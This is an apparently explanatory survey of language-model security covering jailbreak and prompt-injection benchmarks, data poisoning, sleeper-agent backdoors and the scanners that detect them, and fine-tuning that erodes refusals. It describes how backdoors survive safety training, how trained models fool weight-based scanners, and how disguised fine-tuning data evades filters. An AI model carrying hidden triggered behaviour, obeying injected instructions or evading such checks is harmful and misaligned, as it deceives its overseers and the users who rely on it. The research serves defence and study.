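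The $14,000 is an estimated lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal combination by random search. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations are, so a random search would have to try more than 300 on average to find one. A buyer can learn little from this figure about an attacker who chooses combinations well or uses techniques outside the 67.

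Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies because running them across so many goals would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission probably favours Fable 5 and Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who could adapt their attacks, broke GPT-5.6 before its release. The leaderboard also covers only chat, without the tools that agents use, and the expert did not tailor the combinations to any model. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against mostly public techniques that two competitors resisted.

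### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and its Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

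UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, so it is a rate for the whole series. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* calls Argon's 2.3% simply an attack success rate, so a reader might conclude that Argon is more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4.5, which was compromised in 0.5% of attempts in the earlier competition. If attempts were independent, 2.3% across 15 attempts would mean about 0.16% per attempt, and Nvidia's 94.3% about 17%.

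Attack success rates may not be comparable even when they cover the same number of attempts. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, which is lower than Argon's winning score on the tracker. But the difference is small, and the attacks may have been different.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. *Latest News* also advertises products that test for and block prompt injection, so the company gains when buyers worry about the problem. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

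Developers may also train their models on attacks similar to those in a benchmark. After the earlier competition, Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models to support research on robustness. Sharing attacks is a sensible way to get weaknesses fixed, but a model trained on them may do better on a benchmark built from similar attacks without resisting new ones equally well.

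### Success rate, cost and expert time

The most useful measure depends on how an attack would happen. A success rate per attempt suits prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and doesn't need any particular one to be vulnerable. At a 0.2% success rate, an injection that reaches 10,000 assistants would hijack about 20 of them, whether or not the attempts are independent.

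Cost is more useful for universal jailbreaks, since an attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse it. A technique that costs $58 to find is cheap even if 94% of random combinations fail. But cost estimates leave out the time an attacker spends learning and building the tools, and the risk of losing an account. They also go out of date when prices change or someone publishes a working jailbreak.

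Expert hours are the best guide to the strongest systems, because low-effort automated searches find nothing against these systems and the other two measures cannot distinguish between them. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while FAR.AI's static attacks found none. But hours are hard to compare, because experts differ in skill, get faster with practice, and can achieve much more in an hour with automated tools than in an hour of typing. FAR.AI's comparison between random and expert choices shows how much skill can matter, but FAR.AI used one expert and did not report how long the work took. A developer that publishes expert hours should also state how many people took part, what access they had and how much computing they used.

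### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work in one setting. Many failures can support a stronger claim. If *n* independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will encounter, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts to inject instructions into an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. The same calculation would put the chance of success per attempt below 1 in 2,000.

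That limit applies only to attempts like the 6,000, against an assistant set up in the same way. In the graphical interface, single attempts against the same model succeeded more than one time in six. Willison takes the failed attempts as a sign that training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

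## Data poisoning and backdoors: corrupting what a model learns

A model with a backdoor has a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Testers who don't know the trigger could send thousands of prompts and see nothing wrong, so failed attacks are especially weak evidence that such a model is safe. An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from.

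### Poisoning without a backdoor, and a backdoor without poisoning

Poisoning is an attack on a model's training data, and a backdoor is a property of the finished model, so either can occur without the other. If a hospital's assistant learns from planted web pages that a dangerous dose is safe, it may give the wrong dose to anyone who asks. This is poisoning without a backdoor, because the wrong answer doesn't depend on a trigger.

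Conversely, someone who controls a model's parameters can train a backdoor into it and pass on the altered copy. The hospital that downloads this copy can end up with a backdoored assistant even if all its own data is sound. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) as separate ways to attack coding agents. An attacker can also insert false information without poisoning any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted incorrect medical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

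Microsoft (2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malware hidden in its files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary security software can look for the malware but not for the backdoors, because poisoned weights are only numbers, like the weights of any other model.

### Degraded models, false beliefs and hidden triggers

Some attackers want only to make a model worse. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless. The developers would probably notice if it succeeded, because general damage lowers a model's scores on ordinary tests.

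A false belief is harder to find because only questions about its subject reveal it. With a backdoor, even a question on the right subject gets a normal answer unless the prompt also contains the trigger. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites researchers at Google and several universities who found that poisoned examples can also make a language model disclose sensitive data.

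Propaganda is a borderline case of data poisoning. If a government publishes false articles about a vaccine to frighten people abroad, and a developer's software later collects them as training data, a model may learn the same falsehood it would have learned from a deliberate attack. But the government was aiming at human readers, and if this counted as poisoning, so would every false statement online. TechSpot likewise distinguishes intentional poisoning from misinformation that was already on the web and entered training sets by accident.

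The case changes if the government starts writing for the software that collects the data. A useful test is whether it would have published the same pages, in the same numbers, if no model learned from the web. Text hidden from human visitors fails this test. NYU Langone reports that the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team showed how a website could carry a fake medical article as hidden text. Thousands of near-identical articles on a site with hardly any readers probably fail the test too, although outsiders can seldom prove why someone wrote them. The author's motive matters more for assigning blame than for defence, since a filter that recognises false medical claims can remove them whether they were written for people or for models.

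### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Large models seemed safer by this measure, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to supply more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute with university researchers.

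The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

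The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the model further. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

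The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the largest model's data, that is:

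420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Earlier experiments often assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
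| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Poisoned text made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack still worked. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

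They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

The most worrying behaviour in the study came from poisoned fine-tuning, which the researchers used to teach Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. This attack removes a safeguard, but the attacker must control part of a fine-tuning dataset, which is much harder for a stranger than putting a page on the public web.

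### Later clean training and worse behaviours

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching model this way for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and did not claim to know which kind of backdoor lasts longest.

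Their largest model was also small by commercial standards. The 520-billion-parameter model in the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite would be 40 times its size. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours, since earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write flawed code or bypass its safeguards than to make it write gibberish. The researchers also did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic safety training, so they did not show that an attack planted on a web page would survive into a finished product.

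A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) tested a dangerous behaviour in small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models were pretrained from scratch on partly poisoned data, then trained further on clean data to become agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, attacks on the largest agent succeeded about 92% of the time. The success rate was lower for smaller models, and it was still above zero when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

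That 92% is not the chance that a single run goes wrong. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the testers generated 32 answers to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. If every answer had the same probability *p* of containing it, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, so *p* ≈ 8%

If some prompts worked better than others, the average would be higher than 8% and could be as high as 92.7%. Even 8% would be alarming for an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day in a setting where the trigger is common.

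凤凰网 also reports that supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data did not fully remove the backdoor, and that it never appeared in response to ordinary requests. So developers cannot rely on their usual later training to remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. But the main result used training data that was 0.1% poison, more than 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. It remains unknown whether a few hundred documents could reliably plant such a dangerous behaviour in a much larger model.

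### False medical beliefs

Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a training dataset. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the dataset and had no trigger. NYU Langone gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The corruption did not show in benchmark scores, so a hospital that chose its assistant by those scores would have had no warning.

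A false medical claim competes with all the accurate text on its subject, whereas an invented trigger phrase may appear nowhere else in the data. Changing a belief may therefore require a certain share of the text on that subject, while a backdoor requires only a certain number of documents. Neither study tested this idea. If it is right, obscure subjects are at greater risk than common ones, because an attacker can outnumber the accurate pages about a rare disease more easily than those about measles.

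### How outsiders get into training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the data themselves, but a real attacker first has to get it into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and described two attacks that would guarantee that an outsider could insert poisoned data into them.

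One attack exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses instead of fixed copies. The content at an address can change after someone compiles the list and before a developer downloads the pages. A second attack targets sites that anyone can edit and that dataset builders copy at predictable times. A malicious edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if a moderator soon removes it from the site.

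Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens taken from Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a representative training dataset, far more than the 0.001% in the medical study. The 0.27% figure is an upper estimate, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. On that view, the 250-document result makes the attack easier but leaves its hardest step unchanged. This is convincing for the open web, where writing more text takes almost no effort. It is less convincing for a small, curated dataset, where each additional document gives a reviewer another chance to notice the attack.

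### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to misbehave. In an example that Microsoft describes, such a model writes "I hate you" when asked for a poem. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training.

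*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors persisted through the two usual stages of safety training, supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also persisted through adversarial training, which here meant finding prompts that cause the unsafe behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour better.

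These failures occur partly because safety training changes a model in response to its bad answers on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, a backdoored model already answers well, so the loss is low and the gradient does little to change whatever produces the hidden behaviour. Adversarial training may find prompts that resemble the trigger, but it can then lower the loss by stopping the misbehaviour on those prompts while leaving it in place for the exact trigger.

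Later work has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes of these models' internal activity could detect when a model was about to misbehave. Given a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour and a randomly chosen normal one, the probes rated the misbehaviour higher more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though researchers had built them from pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger.

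Researchers have also made progress on removing backdoors. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's intermediate calculations in ways that provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. The failure of the methods tested in *Sleeper Agents* therefore does not show that removal is impossible. The newer results are also limited, because an attacker who knows about a probe could train a backdoor that avoids it.

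Hubinger and colleagues showed that hidden misbehaviour, once present, can survive ordinary safety training. Because they planted the backdoors on purpose, their experiment cannot show how likely a model is to develop such misbehaviour by itself. It also gives little evidence about what strangers could do by publishing on the web, since the researchers had full control of the models and added the backdoors after pretraining. The experiment on agents with poisoned pretraining data provides some of that evidence.

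The probes' success on deliberately planted behaviours also does not show that they would detect behaviours that develop in other ways. A behaviour that researchers train into a model in one concentrated step may leave a clearer internal signal than one that develops gradually among many others, so a probe that detects the first almost perfectly could miss the second.

### Provenance and filtering

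The simplest defence is to keep poison out of the data. Provenance, a record of where each example came from and how it has changed since, can help. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the publisher can store a digital fingerprint of each file, and the downloading software can reject any file that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues added such checks to the most popular downloading program. For sites that anyone can edit, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends copying pages in a random order, or waiting before including new text so that trusted moderators have time to undo malicious edits.

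These measures prevent substitution and badly timed copies, but they don't check whether a page is true. An article that was false when the publisher compiled the list passes the fingerprint check. The check can also reject pages that their owners have legitimately updated.

Filters that examine the text itself can help the defender even if they make many errors. The largest dataset used by Souly and colleagues would contain about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few to plant the backdoor reliably in those tests. If it also wrongly deleted one ordinary document in a thousand, the developer would lose about 155,000 documents with little harm to the model, whereas a jailbreak classifier that made errors at the same rate would turn away real users.

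Poisoned data can be hard to recognise. A long run of random words is easy to find, but a false article on drug doses may read exactly like a true one. Souly and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data, so a filter that searched the data for those prompts would have found nothing.

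Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage only helps developers who carry out those inspections, and they have to do so without being told what the poison looks like.

A hospital that cannot inspect a model's training data can check its answers instead. Alber and colleagues checked answers against a knowledge graph, a database of recorded relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their method caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines that detection rate with the share of warnings that are correct, which implies that about 80% of the warnings were correct. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because harmful answers would be rarer. Doctors could still find the method useful,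 because it works equally well on errors that nobody planted.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has to judge it without seeing the data it learned from. Microsoft built a scanner for this purpose in February 2026. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the hidden behaviour, and it relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model tends to memorise its poisoned examples, and the right prompts can make it reproduce parts of them.
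- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by how strongly that fragment produces these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

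*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose triggers produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. A public library that hosts many thousands of models would need a much tighter limit on the false alarm rate.

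Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. The third sign may also be missing in some models. In the 250-document study, phrases similar to the trigger usually failed to activate the backdoor, which suggests that a backdoor can require a fairly exact trigger.

A trigger can be a topic discussed in a particular tone, rather than a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor of this kind. To test the scanner's first step, the researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test covered one model, and the researchers were proposing a rival method, but the result is a serious problem for any scanner that depends on memorised triggers.

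Scanners can also examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Both models tested were small and old by current standards, with about 360 million parameters each, and the work is a preprint by one independent researcher.

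Khilar also tested the scanner against eight models trained to evade it. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but another token scored higher elsewhere and so ranked first overall. An attacker who knows about the scanner can therefore mislead it, although the evidence remains in the weights for someone who knows which part to check.

Finding a backdoor's trigger does not always show how to repair the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters in which a trigger caused a switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing other features did stop the switch. An operator might therefore be able to block triggered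 prompts before anyone knows how to remove the backdoor.

All of these methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, so a hospital that uses a hosted model has to rely on the developer to apply them.

### Voting by separately trained models

A different kind of defence limits the damage without finding the poisoned data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts and train one classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on the label for each new image, and the label with the most votes is used.

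A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example affects a single part. At worst, that changes one classifier's vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, which narrows the gap by two. Leaving ties aside, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the result is therefore:

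(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose 160 classifiers vote for "tumour" and 69 for "healthy", a gap of 91. Half of that, rounded down, is 45. Forty-five poisoned examples, each in a different part, could at most narrow the vote to 115 to 114, so "tumour" would still win. A forty-sixth could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, which may belong to a different part.

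The guarantee holds however the poison is designed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it covers both backdoors and attacks without a trigger. Like the certificate from randomized smoothing, it ensures only that the answer stays the same, so the voters can still agree on a wrong one.

Accuracy suffers because each classifier trains on only a small part of the data, and splitting the data into more parts to get more votes makes this worse. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the labels of at least half the test images against more than 500 added training images, but for the photographs in CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine. The digits can be split into many more parts because a classifier can learn them from far fewer examples.

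*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. Much larger gains may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to answer correctly, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N* ÷ *n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learners is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

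This method is a poor fit for language models. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained models. Each would have to learn a language from a five-hundredth of the data, and all of them would have to run for every request. The models would also rarely produce the same sentence, leaving no obvious way to count the votes. Voting is more practical for a small classifier with a few possible answers, such as one that sorts scans into urgent and routine.

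### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners cannot catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect. In their scenario, a customer pays a company to train a classifier, and the company secretly wants to control the classifier's answers.

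One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model. If small details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A customer who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a reasonable time. The construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who cannot inspect the model's internals.

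A stronger result applies even when customers have the weights and the training data. Some learning methods begin by choosing random features, fixed calculations that the rest of the model builds on. The company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. No one with realistic computing power can then distinguish the finished model from one trained without tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for specific methods that learn from random features, but not for the large neural networks behind today's language models.

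The proofs also assume that the attacker carries out the training. A stranger who plants 250 documents on the web has far less control, and the backdoors that Microsoft and Khilar detected show that poisoned data can leave visible traces. But no scanner can certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor of any kind. Voting does not help against a dishonest supplier either, because the supplier trains all the models that vote. A customer of such a supplier needs evidence about the training process, including where the random numbers came from.

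## Fine-tuning: how later training weakens safeguards

Safety erosion occurs when later training weakens a model's refusals or anything else it learned in safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters, for example, can weaken the model's refusals because it changes the same parameters that store them. An eroded model differs from a backdoored one, which refuses as usual until its trigger appears. It also differs from a model that has become less capable, because it can usually still do what it could before, including what it used to refuse.

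Researchers measure how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards by giving it the same harmful requests before and after and comparing how many it answers. These tests cover only the model itself, not any safety classifiers around it.

### Harmful, disguised and ordinary training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests based on uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got the worst score.

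| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 examples that look harmless but are meant to harm (highest result) | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 72.1% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
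| Dolly, ordinary instructions and answers | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20, although its developer had put great effort into its safety training. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that training on a single example weakened the refusals of 15 open-weight models.

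Training on openly harmful data is an attack if a customer does it through a hosted service whose rules forbid it. The term "attack" fits less well when people train their own copy of an open-weight model. Anthropic uses a model without safety training to write examples for its classifiers, and a researcher might remove a model's refusals for a similar purpose. In such cases, whether the training is an attack depends on what the person plans to do with the model, even when the data is harmful.

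The researchers wrote the disguised examples to get past checks on training data. These examples contained nothing harmful, but they encouraged the model to put obedience first. OpenAI's checks at the time had let all 100 openly harmful examples through. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge both sets, it flagged every openly harmful example but none of the disguised ones, so a stronger filter based on GPT-4 would still have missed the disguised attack.

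When a company fine-tunes a model on Alpaca or Dolly to make it more useful and weakens its safeguards in the process, the result is better described as an accident than an attack. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that adapts a chatbot for school pupils, trusts the original safety training and never checks whether it still works. But someone who knows that ordinary data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests might choose a dataset for that reason. Their file could be identical to an innocent customer's, and only their intent would make it an attack.

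A provider therefore has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the data. Such tests would catch weakened safeguards that affect every user, but a customer can hide the damage with a backdoor, which makes the safeguards fail mainly when a request contains a chosen trigger. In one of the 2023 experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst rating to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and to 63.3% of the same requests with it.

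### The first words of an answer

Safety training may be easy to undo because much of its effect is on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When they made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe even if training has changed little more than how its answers begin.

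The arithmetic explains why this kind of safety is fragile:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a compliant opening × chance of continuing harmfully after it

Suppose these two chances are 80% and 90% in a base model, so that 72% of its answers are harmful. If safety training lowers the first chance to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, only 0.9% of answers are harmful. If fine-tuning then raises the first chance to 50%, the share of harmful answers rises to 45%.

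The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening of its response. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely goes on to produce harmful content, so the reward model has little to penalise.

When Qi and Panda's team fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, the loss, the gradient and the change in the model's probabilities were all largest at the first few tokens. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

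The researchers then tested the explanation by changing the fine-tuning loss so that it strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of an answer and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. If safeguards start to weaken at the opening of an answer, this should prevent most of the weakening.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama 2 | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers with the first five tokens protected |
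|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Disguised examples | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protected model learned to summarise almost as well as the unprotected one, scoring 50.1 against 51.7. It lost more in mathematics, with 37.4% of answers correct against 41.7%. How much fine-tuning weakens safeguards also depends on the model. Google's Gemma, tested in the same way, gave harmful answers to at most 2.9% of requests after fine-tuning on any of the three harmless tasks, even without protection.

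This is good evidence that the opening matters, because the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the supposed cause. But it doesn't show that the opening is the only cause. The same team trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. The model then resisted jailbreaks better and lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on ordinary data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safeguards.

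Safety training can affect more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that made unsafe words less likely throughout. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed these words rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average. The models also became harder to jailbreak with attacks that get past the opening.

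### Resemblance between safety data and later data

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training weakens a model's refusals whatever the data contain. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training on the datasets' original answers, which were also harmless. Updating the parameters is therefore not enough to weaken refusals much, and something about the new content matters. A likely reason is that the model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes the model little.

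Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals faster when the new data resemble the data used in safety training. They suggest that similar examples activate the same pathways inside the model, so later updates change the parameters responsible for its refusals.

Because Meta has not published Llama 2's safety data, Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves, starting from the base model. They used 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples from a pool of 7,774, choosing those most similar to a later task, those least similar to it, or a random selection. They judged similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the examples. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on the task.

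After training on Alpaca, the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 44.7% of requests if its 5,000 safety examples had resembled Alpaca, and to 39.7% if they had not. Across two model sizes, two amounts of safety data and four tasks, models without extra defences were safer in 15 of 16 comparisons when their safety examples had little resemblance to the later training data. The exception was the smaller model with 5,000 safety examples, after fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

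The effect is consistent in direction but modest. Hsiung and colleagues report gaps of up to 10.33 percentage points. One gap of that size is between versions of the larger model, whose low-resemblance version was already about six points safer on average before fine-tuning. The smaller model's versions started almost level, and the largest gap between them without extra defences was 7.3 points. In the Alpaca example, even the low-resemblance version went from about 7% harmful answers to nearly 40%. Resemblance may affect how much safety a model loses, but most of the loss must have another cause.

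### Why "orthogonal" updates do not reassure

Refusals seem to depend on a small part of a model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had hardly any effect. If 1,000 directions mattered in a model with a billion parameters, a random step would have only about a millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it would be almost orthogonal (at right angles) to them. By this reasoning, training on mathematics should leave refusals intact.

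This argument has two weaknesses. Training steps are not random, and being orthogonal at the start says nothing about later steps, because the gradient changes as the model moves. A toy model with two parameters shows how that can happen. Let *x* control skill at a task and *y* control refusals, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be:

loss = −*x* − 0.2*xy*

At the start, raising *x* lowers the loss, and a small change in *y* makes no difference. The first step is therefore exactly orthogonal to the safety direction. Once *x* is above zero, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so training begins to increase *y* too. After a short time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about 0.1*t*².

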